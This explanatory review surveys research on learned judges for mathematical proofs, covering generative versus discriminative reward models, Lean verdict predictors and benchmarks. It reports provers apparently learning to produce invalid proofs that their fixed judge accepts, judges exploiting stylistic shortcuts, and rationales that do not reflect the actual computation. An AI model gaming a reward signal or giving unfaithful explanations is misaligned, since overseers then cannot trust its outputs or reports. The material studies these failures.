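For the hardest problems, the finished model ran a long search, starting with 64 proofs and writing 64 critiques of each. It then took the 64 best proofs, selected eight critiques of each, and wrote a revised proof in response to each selected critique. It repeated this process until a proof passed all 64 critiques, for up to 16 rounds.

Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. It solved four of the six problems from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

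These results are better evidence about the judge than the critique scores are, because people outside the training loop did the grading. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks. On the others, the model usually pointed out real faults in its own work. But both observations cover only 24 problems, and the judge read each proof 64 times, which is much more computation than a training reward normally gets. Shao and colleagues also don't report a prover trained without the critique grader, so how much the grader contributed is unknown. Some of their other gains, including those on 91 in-house problems, are weaker evidence because their own judge did the grading.

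### Twenty thousand proofs, labeled by vote

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-RM*, used people mainly to decide which machine-made labels to trust. Their training set has 20,904 proofs, each labeled correct or incorrect, for problems mostly from olympiads and the Putnam. About 3,700 of the proofs are official solutions, around 650 were written by students, and 1,500 are obvious failures, such as refusals to answer.

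Models produced the remaining 15,000 proofs by writing new ones, rephrasing existing ones, or rewriting a masked part of an existing one. Each method tends to produce its own errors. One new proof relies on "a theorem by E.J. Cohn" that may not exist. One partly rewritten proof describes how to win a game by setting traps for the opponent, but never shows that the player can set one. Rephrased proofs are usually correct, but their errors can be hard to spot among more than a thousand words of sound reasoning.

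DeepSeek-R1 then judged each proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged it once each. The researchers kept a proof only if all five verdicts agreed. They also divided the model-written proofs into batches by source, method and model, and people checked a sample from each batch. The researchers discarded the whole batch if people and models agreed too rarely, with a final threshold of 90%.

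Twelve of the 30 batches failed. One consisted of solutions to USA Mathematical Olympiad problems that GPT-5-mini had rephrased. In the sample, 13 proofs had received five rejections, but people agreed with the rejection in only about four cases. In another failed batch, about six of 19 unanimously accepted Putnam proofs were wrong. For some kinds of proof, five matching verdicts are therefore weak evidence of whether the proof is correct.

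In the 18 accepted batches, people agreed with about 94% of the labels they checked. This figure probably overstates the labels' accuracy slightly, because the researchers chose batches that had high agreement in small samples. A batch can also pass with poor labels for one of its two classes. One accepted batch supplied 1,252 proofs labeled correct and 75 labeled incorrect. People had checked 22 of its labels, and the only "incorrect" label among them was wrong.

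The audit took less than 100 hours of human work. Yang and colleagues estimate that checking every proof by hand would have taken at least 1,200.

The judge earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, with no reward for the quality of its reasons. In early runs, this led to sudden collapses in accuracy. Shortly before a collapse, the reasoning often became strange while the verdict was still right. In one response, the judge went back and forth about whether to print "True" or "False", mentioned several vague errors and rejected the proof, which was indeed invalid. Because the verdict was correct, this reward would reinforce the whole response, including the reasoning.

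Yang and colleagues made two changes. The first was to add a fluency judge, a general-purpose model that reads the reasoning and filters out incoherent responses. In one stretch of training, it flagged 0.6% to 2.0% of responses, and manual inspection found it was right about 96% of the time.

The second concerns the weight of each token. If every response counts equally in training, a token in a response of 10,000 tokens has a tenth of the weight of one in a response of 1,000. Under this weighting, the judge drifted toward very short reasoning. Weighting every token equally let long responses dominate, and the judge became more and more verbose. A weighting between the two kept training stable for more than 300 steps.

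The fluency judge doesn't check the mathematics. The complaint that 4k² might be odd is a perfectly fluent sentence, so it would pass.

Training raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on 238 human-graded proofs from 71.6% to 76.8%. Nearly all the gain came from rejecting more invalid proofs. The judge's false-positive rate, the share of invalid proofs it accepts, fell from about 56% to 43%, which is still high for a reward model. The 32-billion-parameter version reached about 82% and gained 11 to 12 points on two sets of proofs collected by other groups.

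A further test raises doubts about what the smaller judge learned. Yang and colleagues had a model rewrite the test proofs in the styles of an online forum, a textbook and a research article, keeping the logical structure. The judge's accuracy was 76.8% on the original proofs, but 58.2% on the forum versions, 68.5% on the textbook versions and 67.5% on the article versions. Its advantage over the untrained model fell from 5.2 points to between 1.5 and 3.3. Much of the benefit of training therefore disappeared when only the presentation was supposed to change, though Yang and colleagues present the remaining gains as a sign of robustness. Rewriting may have made some labels wrong, especially in the forum style, which leaves out steps.

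A judge could also do well on the training data by recognizing from a proof's style how it was produced. About 89% of the rephrased proofs and all the official solutions are labeled correct, while about 72% of the partly rewritten proofs are labeled incorrect.

### Stricter or better at mathematics?

Mahdavi and colleagues found similar shortcuts in the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of model-written proofs with human grades. They wrote a rule that predicts a proof is correct if it contains three dashes in a row and doesn't contain the word "triangle", and incorrect otherwise. The rule was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4.1. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with dashes.

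To find out whether a judge follows the mathematics, they built a test without these clues. For each of 19 hard problems with whole-number answers, they collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. Precision, the share of accepted solutions that have the right answer, would be 50% for a judge that ignores the content.

They then trained a Qwen3 judge with 30 billion parameters on the corpus's roughly 3,000 training proofs, with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. The table compares the trained judge with the untrained model, under both the same instructions and stricter ones. Recall is the share of correct proofs, or of solutions with the right answer, that the judge accepts.

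| Judge | Precision, contest proofs | Recall, contest proofs | Precision, final answers | Recall, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions, untrained | 22.9% | 100.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Standard instructions, trained | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| Strict instructions, untrained | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |

Training more than doubled the precision on contest proofs but changed the precision on final answers by only 2.2 points, which is within the normal variation between runs. Half of the final-answer solutions have right answers and half have wrong ones, so we can work out what share of each the judge accepted. Before training, it accepted 67% of the right ones and 44% of the wrong ones. Afterward, it accepted 17% and 10%, so it had become much stricter but only slightly better at telling the two apart.

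Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge learned to reject proofs in the wrong style, such as those with missing justifications, and to set a better threshold. The last row of the table supports this explanation, since stricter instructions without training produced nearly the same figures.

Another reading is possible, because a solution can reach the right answer without proving it, and a strict judge may have been right to turn down many of the solutions it rejected. But 37% of the solutions it accepted had wrong answers, so those can't be valid. The high precision on contest proofs doesn't settle which reading is right, since one developer's model, Google's Gemini, wrote most of the correct proofs in that set.

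The experiment doesn't show that all judges trained on graded proofs have this problem. The training set was small, and human graders of the corpus are right only about 90% of the time. Mahdavi and colleagues expect that improving the judge's mathematics would require harder proofs and longer training. Shao and colleagues trained a stronger model over several rounds with graded critiques, and the contest results suggest that their judge does follow the argument. They have released the model, so anyone with enough computing power could give it the same final-answer test.

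### Does the critique explain the verdict?

A critique can be true without being the reason for the verdict. For example, a judge could lean towards rejecting a proof because of its style and then cite a real fault. A critique is faithful if it describes the computation that led to the verdict, which is a different sense of the word from the faithfulness of a formal statement. A true critique can help someone repair a proof whether or not it is faithful, but a developer needs a faithful one to predict the judge's mistakes.

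*Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) tests a possible way to tie a model's rationale to the claim that follows it. The model processes a problem, a rationale in ordinary language and then a short claim, such as whether Lean accepts a proof. An exact program supplies the correct label for the claim. During training, a small classifier tries to predict that label from the average of the model's hidden states over the rationale. Training adds the classifier's error to the usual loss, so the model learns to make the label decodable, meaning that the classifier can recover it from those states.

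The Lean experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and 1,000 training examples with verdicts from Lean. The theorems were very simple, and the invalid proofs had faults such as a wrong lemma or a missing line. The classifier was right on all the test examples with the extra loss and on about 50% of them without it.

They then paired proofs with mismatched rationales. For example, one theorem was that p and q together imply "p and q". Its valid proof, `exact And.intro hp hq`, came with the rationale "A proof of p alone does not prove the conjunction p and q." The classifier predicted that Lean would reject the proof. Across 200 such swaps, its predictions matched the rationale every time and almost never matched the proof. A second classifier, which read the hidden states over the proof instead of the rationale, did the opposite.

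So the classifier reached perfect accuracy on ordinary examples by using the rationale's wording and ignoring the proof it described. The rationales came from a small stock of sentences written for either valid or invalid proofs, so the classifier only had to recognize which kind it was given.

In another experiment with artificial data, the internal states did affect the output. When the researchers copied the hidden states of one rationale into the processing of another example, the model's claim changed to match in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% for a model trained without the extra loss.

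The clearest failure involved computer code. A model had to explain a program and make claims about it, such as how its running time grows with input size. The classifier recovered the right labels 98.6% of the time, but the explanations described other programs. For selection sort, whose running time grows with the square of the list's length, a model made the correct structured claims, but its explanation read "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave the wrong running time. In a follow-up with two versions of GPT-2, only about 18% of the explanations stated the right running time, fewer than guessing among the three options would give.

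Weighting the extra loss up to 10,000 times as heavily didn't improve the text. The classifier was already perfect after the first pass through the data, so its error provided no further training signal.

Ananthula and Kumarappan acknowledge that they trained the model on explanations that didn't match the code. The mismatched prose is therefore partly a product of the design, and the experiment can't show how often unfaithful explanations arise naturally. It does show that correct information in the hidden states and correct claims beside the text don't guarantee a correct explanation. The models were tiny by current standards, and none was a judge trained to write critiques of difficult proofs.

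They suggest reinforcement learning that rewards the generated text itself, combined with tests that alter the rationale and check whether the claim changes. The critique grader in DeepSeekMath-V2 already does something like the first part, since it rewards critiques for being true and for supporting the grade. It doesn't test whether the critique produced the grade. One could test this by replacing a trained judge's critique with a false one just before it gives its grade, then measuring how often the grade matches the false critique and how often it still matches the proof.

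## Generative and discriminative judges compared

A generative judge may write thousands of tokens about a proof before giving its verdict, while a discriminative judge only has to read the proof. The extra computation is worthwhile only if it makes the verdicts noticeably better. In most direct comparisons on math problems it does, but the advantage can shrink or reverse once researchers account for the computation used in writing. Milikic and colleagues ran the largest comparison on complete Lean proofs and also used their judges to train a prover.

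### The early results

Zhang and colleagues argued for GenRM in 2024 using results from best-of-N selection. For each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 16 solutions and a judge with 9 billion parameters picked one. A single solution had the right answer 73% of the time, compared with 93.4% for the solution GenRM picked.

The same judge also improved results on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems that it hadn't trained on. Using it to pick one of 32 solutions to each problem raised the success rate from 28% to 44.6%. The discriminative judge did worse on both sets. On MATH, GenRM needed only five solutions per problem to match the discriminative judge's result with 32.

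Zhang and colleagues also tested both judges on exam questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, again after training only on grade-school problems:

| Subject | Single solution | Discriminative judge | GenRM with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
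| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

GenRM's lead over the discriminative judge grows from half a point on the easiest subject to 3.5 points on the hardest. The version that outputs "Yes" or "No" without first writing a rationale matched the discriminative judge or did slightly better, so almost all of GenRM's advantage comes from the rationales.

One problem shows how a rationale can help a judge catch an error. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and buys three streaming services. The first costs $10, and the other two normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying them together. The solution used $10 as the full price of both discounted services, so it priced the pair at $8. The discriminative judge gave this solution a score of 0.999. GenRM recalculated the price of the pair as $16, and its average score was 0.0015.

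However, the discriminative judge trained only on labels marking each solution correct or incorrect, while GenRM also trained on Gemini's rationales. Some of GenRM's lead may therefore come from this richer training data rather than from the reasoning it writes when judging.

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) removed a different confound by building all its judges from the same starting models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The judges trained on PRM800K, the human-labeled dataset, and then chose among 16 solutions to each GSM8K or MATH problem. The generative judges again did better, but they had also trained on rationales written by QwQ-32B, a much larger model, so the difference in training data remained.

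The generative judge that assessed whole solutions also did slightly better than the one that assessed steps, and its lead was much larger outside mathematics. One reason is that a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer, as 15.3% of the solutions in ProcessBench do. A step judge rejects such a solution at the first error, which counts as a mistake when solutions are graded by their final answers. This argument against step judges is weaker for proofs, because a proof that relies on a false step is invalid.

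Generative judges may also need fewer labels. In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), a generative judge trained on about 8,000 step labels beat discriminative judges trained on orders of magnitude more. This matters more for qualities such as clarity, which experts must grade, than for the validity of Lean proofs, which Lean can check automatically.

### The cost of a written verdict

If a model writes N solutions and a generative judge writes M rationales about each, the total number of long texts is

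N + N · M = N(1 + M).

If a generative judge writes 32 rationales for each of 32 solutions, the total is 1,056 generated texts, only 32 of which are attempts at the problem. A discriminative judge needs the same 32 attempts but evaluates each in one forward pass, which processes the whole text at once. Writing a rationale is much slower because it takes a separate pass for every new token.

Lee and colleagues timed both kinds of judge on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their discriminative judges took 0.0005 seconds per solution. The generative judge of whole solutions took 0.0571 seconds with ten rationales, about 114 times as long.

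### Which judge wins on a fixed budget

Computation spent on judging could instead pay for more attempts at the problem. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared GenRM with majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and needs no judge at all. They assumed that a rationale from their trained judge is twice as long as a solution, so S solutions with V rationales each cost as much as

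S · (1 + 2V)

solutions alone. Eight solutions with 32 rationales each cost as much as 520 unjudged solutions.

With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, GenRM needed eight times as much computation as voting to reach the same success rate. It beat voting's best result by 3.8%, but used 128 times as much computation. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so GenRM's advantage appeared only after generating more solutions had almost stopped helping voting.

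The judge helped more on hard problems. On the most difficult level of MATH, it achieved a relative improvement of up to 30% over voting. On the 2024 AIME, a harder American competition, its success rate was almost double that of voting, but it used 256 times the computation. A better judge reduces the computation needed, since the trained version of GenRM used up to 16 times less than the same model with only a prompt.

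Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing amount of computation between solutions and rationales. In their main experiment, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of rationales per solution in proportion to C^0.39, where C is the total computation. With ten times as much computation, it should therefore be best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many rationales for each.

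Their study had no discriminative judge. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained one with 1.5 billion parameters and compared it with Heimdall, a generative judge with 32 billion. Both judged a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's solutions to the 2025 AIME. When choosing among 32 solutions, the discriminative judge alone was correct 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for voting. With many candidates, at least one wrong solution is more likely to get a very high score.

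Combining the judge with voting raised the result to 69.1%. The method groups solutions by their final answer and gives each answer a the score

(mean judge score) − 0.5 · ln N / (n + 1),

where n is the number of solutions that reached it. With N = 32, an answer that appears once loses about 0.87, while one that appears nine times loses about 0.17. A rare answer can still win, but only if the judge strongly prefers it.

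On one GPU, writing the 32 solutions took 1,434 seconds, and the discriminative judge scored them in 1.66 seconds. Heimdall needed 3,424 seconds to write two rationales for each solution. The same formula combined each judge's scores with voting. The discriminative judge was more accurate for total budgets below 22.5 minutes, and Heimdall did better above that. In arithmetic operations, the crossover came at 2.2 × 10^16, roughly the number needed to write 35 solutions without judging them.

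The discriminative judge's largest reported lead, 15.3% at a budget of 13.8 minutes, is not typical. According to the timing data, Heimdall could judge only about two solutions in that time. With two more minutes it could judge four, and the lead fell to 2.8%.

The difference in the judges' sizes also makes writing a rationale seem to need more compute than it does. Heimdall used about 76 times as many operations as the discriminative judge to assess each solution once. Heimdall has 32 billion parameters and the discriminative judge has 1.5 billion, so Heimdall needs about 21 times as many operations per token, and the written rationale accounts for the remaining factor of three or four. The time difference is larger because writing one token at a time uses a GPU inefficiently.

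Both studies' rankings depend on counting final answers, so they do not carry over directly to proofs. Every attempt to prove a theorem ends in the same conclusion, so voting cannot choose between attempts. This rules out both the judge-free baseline that beat GenRM at low budgets and the voting step that made the discriminative judge competitive. For ordinary-language proofs, it is still unknown which type of judge performs better on a fixed budget. For Lean proofs, the checker can select a valid proof exactly, so a learned judge must be faster than Lean to be useful for selection.

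### Three judges for Lean proofs

Milikic and colleagues built three judges to predict whether Lean accepts a proof. They first trained each judge on about 130 million tokens of Lean code and documentation, then on the 4.84 million programs labeled by Lean, 44.8% of which were valid.

- The **encoder**, ModernBERT-large, has 395 million parameters. It reads the program and outputs a probability that it is valid.
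- The **one-token classifier**, Qwen3-8B, answers "true" or "false" immediately. Like the simplest version of GenRM, it writes no reasoning and works much like a discriminative judge.
- The **feedback model**, Qwen3-4B, copies out the program and inserts the goal states and error messages that it expects from Lean. It stops at the first error it predicts.

The feedback model is generative in the sense that it writes text from which a program reads the verdict. It imitates the checker's output instead of arguing in prose, as GenRM does, that a proof is right or wrong. Researchers can therefore compare what it writes with what Lean returns.

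Here is a shortened example of its output, with simplified names and comments:

```lean
theorem ex2 (x : ℝ) (h : 3 / 2 / 3 = x / 10) : x = 5 := by
  -- predicted goal: x = 5
  have k : 3 / 2 / 3 = 1 / 2 := by norm_num
  rw [k] at h
  -- predicted error: rewrite failed, pattern not found
```

The prediction is right, although `h` seems to contain the pattern 3 / 2 / 3. The numbers in `h` are real because x is. Nothing in `k` indicates the type of its numbers, so Lean treats them as natural numbers, for which division rounds down. Both sides of `k` are then 0, which makes it true but useless for rewriting `h`.

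A program counts the proof as invalid if the judge's output contains a predicted error, reaches its length limit, or ends in a goal state with no code after it. Otherwise, it counts the proof as valid.

Milikic and colleagues also combined two of the models into a judge that accepts a proof only if both models do. The one-token classifier rejects every proof it scores below 0.5, and the feedback model examines the rest.

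Milikic and colleagues tested the judges on 68,932 proofs that three public provers wrote for miniF2F and ProofNet. Lean accepted 40.8% of the proofs. The last column below shows how often a judge scores a randomly chosen valid proof above a randomly chosen invalid one, where they report it.

| Judge | Accuracy | Valid proof ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 58.6% | 86.2% |
| One-token classifier | 75.2% | 90.5% |
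| One-token classifier, adjusted threshold | 83.1% | 90.5% |
| Feedback model | 85.1% | – |
| Feedback model, five outputs | 87.4% | 91.9% |
| Combined judge | 87.8% | – |
| Combined judge, five outputs | 88.8% | – |

Rejecting every proof would have given an accuracy of 59.2%, slightly better than the encoder's. The encoder ranks proofs fairly well, so much of its low accuracy comes from its threshold of 0.5, which accepts far too many proofs. The one-token classifier also accepted too many, but the problem was milder. Raising its threshold to 0.86, a value chosen on separate proofs, improved its accuracy by 7.9 points.

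After this adjustment, the feedback model's lead over the classifier drops from 9.9 points to 2.0. The ranking figures are also close, at 91.9% and 90.5%. Both may be inflated, because Lean accepted 61.7% of the miniF2F proofs and only 9.0% of the ProofNet proofs, so a judge could rank many pairs correctly just by recognizing which benchmark each proof came from.

The feedback model's small lead is notable because the model has half as many parameters as the classifier. Ji and colleagues found a similarly small gap between their generative step judge and a value head. But Milikic and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing feedback. For each training program, the classifier learned from one true-or-false label, while the feedback model learned from the goal states along the way and any error message. The feedback model also trained for 536 GPU-hours, compared with 192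 for the classifier. In addition, the classifier's encoder couldn't read the middle of long programs.

A cleaner experiment would be to train one model to predict both the feedback and an immediate verdict, then compare its accuracy with and without writing the feedback first. If the accuracy were the same, the benefit would come from the training data, and developers could skip the feedback when they use the judge.

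The feedback model's accuracy varied less across provers, ranging from 84.3% to 86.7%, while the classifier's ranged from 68.8% to 81.9% with its original threshold. This consistency matters if developers want to use a judge on a new prover without first choosing a new threshold.

The combined judge accepts 97.4% of valid proofs. This rate and its overall accuracy imply that it also accepts about 19% of invalid ones. Using it to choose which proofs Lean checks first helps most when Lean can check very few. In the ProofNet simulation, the combined judge beat a random order by 9.3 points with one check per group, about twice the classifier's lead of 4.7 points. With eight checks per group, the combined judge's lead fell to 1.9 points.

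### Missing and invented feedback

The feedback model is least reliable on invalid proofs, where written feedback would be most useful for making repairs. Milikic and colleagues compared its output with Lean's on 1,002 valid and 1,002 invalid programs. They scored how well the inserted comments matched Lean's, with 1 as a perfect match. The average was 0.969 on valid programs and 0.623 on invalid ones.

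Some of the difference comes from the strict scoring, which counted a comment only if it matched Lean's word for word. In one invalid proof, a step supplied a set where Lean required an ideal, a special kind of subset of a ring. The model predicted an error at the right step and named the same conflict, but its comment didn't count because the wording was different.

More seriously, the model accepted 260 of the 1,002 invalid programs without predicting any error. One of them used the lemma `orderOf_conj`, which Lean reported as unknown. The model treated the lemma as real and wrote a goal state for the steps that followed. The name is plausible, and nothing in the program shows that the lemma doesn't exist. The model can't look the name up as Lean does, so it has to rely on what it learned in training.

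After missing an error, the model tends to keep annotating code that Lean never reached. On invalid programs, it wrote 1.53 times as many comments as there were in Lean's annotations. A prover that used this feedback to make repairs would receive goal states from a proof that had already failed.

### Speed compared with Lean

Milikic and colleagues ran the learned judges on one H100 GPU and Lean on a 64-core server with 64 parallel workers.

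| Method | Proofs per second |
|---|---|
| Encoder | 264 |
| One-token classifier | 4.9 |
| Feedback model | 3.3 |
| Combined judge | 3.5 |
| Lean, 64 workers | 0.8 |

The combined judge is about 4.2 times as fast as Lean in this test. It can be faster than the feedback model alone because the classifier rejects about a third of the proofs before the feedback model runs.

The feedback model is only about a third slower than the one-token classifier, even though it copies out the program. This is partly because it is smaller and partly because most of its output repeats the input, which makes a form of speculative decoding effective. The next eight tokens are guessed by copying them from the input, and the model checks all eight at once. This made the feedback model about three times as fast, but it would help much less with a prose critique, which repeats little of the input.

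Lean's speed depends heavily on the proofs. On 10,000 proofs from the NuminaMath collection, with a different server and the same number of workers, Lean took 0.179 seconds per proof, or about 5.6 proofs per second, which is faster than the combined judge was on the provers' output. Those runs aren't directly comparable, but they show that the 4.2-fold advantage doesn't hold for Lean and learned judges in general. Milikic and colleagues also checked that their Lean setup was reasonably efficient. Kimina Lean Server, a widely used system, was only 8.4% faster on the same 10,000 proofs.

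### Training a prover with predicted verdicts

Milikic and colleagues tested whether the judge's speed is worth its errors by training an 8-billion-parameter prover with GRPO on about 21,800 problems. At each step, the prover attempted each of 128 problems eight times, producing 1,024 proofs.

With Lean alone and a limit of 60 seconds per proof, checking takes about 420 seconds of a 1,050-second step, and the GPUs that generated the proofs sit idle during that time. In the hybrid method, those GPUs run the combined judge while Lean checks the same proofs. After about 90 seconds, the judge has finished and Lean has returned about 43% of its verdicts. The program keeps those verdicts, cancels the remaining checks, and uses the judge's predictions for the other proofs. This shortens the step to 720 seconds, a 31% reduction.

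Giving up on slow proofs sooner could also save some of that time, so as a control, Milikic and colleagues trained with Lean alone and a limit of 13 seconds per proof, which brought checking down to the same 90 seconds. They also varied the judge and tried training without Lean. They evaluated each prover on all 488 miniF2F problems after one pass through the training data. Lean checked the final proofs, so the judge's errors couldn't inflate the results.

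| Source of rewards | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| Lean, 60-second limit | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| Hybrid, combined judge | 62.2% | 72.4% |
| Hybrid, combined judge, second run | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Lean, 13-second limit | 59.8% | 69.7% |
| Combined judge, no Lean | 59.0% | 70.7% |
| Hybrid, one-token classifier | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| Hybrid, encoder | 48.4% | 63.1% |

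Hybrid training nearly matched ordinary Lean training on pass@1 (62.2% against 62.4%) in about two thirds of the time. It scored 2.4 points higher than training with a 13-second limit on Lean, which was equally fast, and 3.2 points higher than training with the judge alone. In this experiment, combining Lean with the judge worked better than using only quick Lean checks, which left some proofs unchecked, or only the judge, which covered every proof but made mistakes.

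The pass@32 results are harder to interpret. Training with Lean alone lowered pass@32, a known effect of GRPO, which can make a prover repeat its most likely proofs and produce fewer rare ones. Pass@32 fell less for the hybrid provers, but the gap between the first hybrid run and the run with the 60-second limit is only about five problems. Milikic and colleagues trained just one prover with each Lean-only setting, so the gap could come from chance differences between runs.

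The judge can correct one kind of error in Lean's rewards. If a valid proof takes longer than 60 seconds to check, the prover gets no credit for it. Of 24,576 sampled attempts, 870 timed out. Milikic and colleagues rechecked these with a ten-minute limit and got a verdict on 797, of which 463 (58.1%) were valid. The combined judge had accepted 80.1% of those valid proofs.

These recovered proofs make up less than 2% of all attempts, so they probably explain little of the result at the 60-second limit. A 13-second limit cuts off more proofs, which may explain why the control did worse. The lost proofs also wouldn't be a random sample, since they are the ones Lean takes longer to check.

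### Rising false-positive rates

The judges became less reliable as training went on. Milikic and colleagues continued the hybrid runs to step 250, well past the step where they had evaluated the provers, and later used Lean to check all the attempts from three steps. The table shows each judge's false-positive rate on those attempts.

| Judge used in training | Step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
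| Combined judge | 17.8% | 25.7% | 28.9% |
| One-token classifier, adjusted threshold | 37.0% | 56.9% | 74.1% |
| Encoder | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

The combined judge's accuracy fell from 87.9% to 81.9% by step 125 and then stayed nearly flat, but its false-positive rate kept rising. Lean's verdict replaced the judge's whenever it arrived in time, so not every false positive led to a wrong reward. If the judge's errors were spread evenly across proofs that are fast and slow to check, about 16% of invalid proofs would have earned a reward at step 250. The true figure could differ, because proofs that are slow to check may be harder to judge.

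The prover may have learned to write the kinds of invalid proof that its judge accepts. Some of the increase could also come from the prover improving, since a better prover makes fewer obvious mistakes and its remaining invalid proofs are harder to detect. That can't explain the increase in the encoder's run, because the prover ended that run worse than it was before training. By step 125 the encoder accepted almost everything, so its accuracy of 29.0% implies that about three in ten of the prover's attempts were valid.

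The encoder is weak evidence about discriminative judges in general, though, because it was already accepting 87.6% of invalid proofs at step 25. The one-token classifier is a more useful comparison because it started with a better threshold, and its false-positive rate still doubled. The combined judge contains a classifier of the same kind, so the feedback model probably prevented many of these false positives. It is unknown whether another classifier in place of the feedback model would have done as well.

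The judge stayed fixed throughout each run. Milikic and colleagues suggest using the Lean verdicts from training to update it between rounds, which might slow the increase, but they haven't tested this.

### When the saving is worthwhile

The 31% saving comes from a university cluster with limited processors for Lean. Milikic and colleagues had 64 Lean workers, while Kimina-Prover Preview reports using 640 processor cores for checking and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 reports thousands. With enough cores to check all 1,024 proofs at once, Lean could in principle finish a batch soon after the 60-second limit, before the learned judge finishes at 90 seconds.

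However, a modest increase might not help. In a separate test, going from 32 to 64 workers raised Lean's throughput by 15%, but going to 96 added less than 1%. Milikic and colleagues think that a few slow checks were holding up each batch.

Training the two models in the combined judge took about 728 GPU-hours. An ordinary Lean-only run took about 400 GPU-hours and a hybrid run about 270, so using the judge saved about 130 GPU-hours per run. At that rate, the savings would exceed the compute used to train the judge after about six runs, not counting the work of collecting and labeling the data. Longer runs would reach that point sooner, but they would also give the false-positive rate more time to rise.

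A judge is also specific to the version of Lean that labeled its training data, here Lean 4.15.0, released in January 2025. When Milikic and colleagues checked 23,092 proofs with both 4.15.0 and the older 4.9.0, the verdicts agreed on 98.9%. Nearly all the differences were proofs that the older version accepted and the newer one rejected. Such differences would matter little for a judge that is wrong on about 12% of proofs, but training it to predict a newer version's exact goal states and error messages would require rerunning the training programs in that version.

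## How well models tell valid Lean proofs from invalid ones

Models trained on Lean's verdicts can predict them with almost 88% accuracy, but prompting an existing model is much less work. Ulusan and colleagues tested 26 existing models, without further training, on their benchmark FormalRewardBench, released in May 2026. Each item pairs a valid proof with an invalid proof of the same theorem, and the model has to prefer the valid one.

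### How the benchmark works

The theorems come from miniF2F. The valid proofs come from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, the strongest open prover when Ulusan and colleagues collected their data. There are 50 pairs for each of five kinds of invalid proof:

- Small edits: Claude Opus 4.5 changes one detail of a valid proof, such as a lemma or a hypothesis.
- Misleading comments: Opus adds comments that justify a real failed proof, written by a DeepSeek or Goedel prover.
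- Typical mistakes: Opus writes a proof with an error that provers often make, such as applying a lemma wrongly.
- Long proofs: Opus writes an elaborate proof with many intermediate steps, and Lean rejects it.
- Python: Opus writes a Python program that tries to solve the problem, where the task calls for a Lean proof.

This pair, adapted from the paper, shows a small edit. First the valid proof:

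```lean
theorem ex2 (a b c : Nat) (h1 : a < b) (h2 : b < c) : a < c :=
  lt_trans h1 h2
```

The invalid version has the same first line, but the second reads:

```lean
  lt_trans h2 h1
```

The lemma `lt_trans` chains two inequalities, so the first must end with the term that begins the second. In the valid proof, `h1` ends with b and `h2` begins with b. If the two are swapped, Lean reports a type mismatch because `h2` ends with c but `h1` begins with a.

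For the four kinds written in Lean, automatic filters kept only invalid proofs that Lean could parse but rejected for a substantial reason, such as a type mismatch, so Lean confirms the labels of 200 pairs. Lean can't parse the Python programs, but they are obviously not Lean proofs.

Opus wasn't prompted to put errors in the long proofs, so their flaws are its own mistakes. The paper illustrates such a mistake with a toy proof that n + 0 = n, ending in the tactic `linarith`. A comment in the code claims that `linarith` can't finish the proof, but the tactic does prove simple linear equalities, so Lean should accept the proof. Even experts can misjudge a four-line proof, which is a good reason to take the benchmark's labels from Lean.

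### What counts as a correct answer

In the pointwise test, a model scores each proof separately and has to give the valid one the higher score. A tie counts as a failure, so a model that gives most proofs the same score does badly.

In the pairwise test, the model sees both proofs and picks one, then picks again with the order reversed. It gets credit only if it is right both times, so a model that guesses at random each time gets credit for 25% of pairs.

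Other judges without any skill would get different scores. One that always picks the first proof would score 0%, and one that consistently chooses by a feature unrelated to validity would score about 50%. A pairwise score of 40% is therefore weak evidence of skill unless we also know how the model's answers depend on the order of the proofs.

### Results by type of model

Opus 4.5 did best on both tests, with 70.1% pointwise and 59.8% pairwise. The averages below are calculated from the individual results.

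| Type of model | Models | Pointwise | Pairwise | Pairwise average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 8 | 41.8–70.1% | 23.1–59.8% | 36.0% |
| Trained judges | 8 | 0–52.8% | 22.0–44.4% | 33.7% |
| General open models | 4 | 8.9–39.8% | 0–37.6% | 23.3% |
| Provers | 6 | 0–36.4% | 0.4–24.4% | 8.4% |

Apart from Opus, the commercial models averaged 32.6% on the pairwise test, slightly less than the trained judges. These judges learned from examples of better and worse responses, mostly outside formal mathematics. One of them, Con-J-Qwen2-7B, has only 7 billion parameters but scored 42.8%, ahead of GPT-5.2's 39.7%.

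On the pairwise test, 17 of the 26 models scored above the 25% expected by chance, although the paper concludes that most models perform at or below chance. With 250 pairs, a model that guesses could easily score 30%, so about twelve are clearly above chance.

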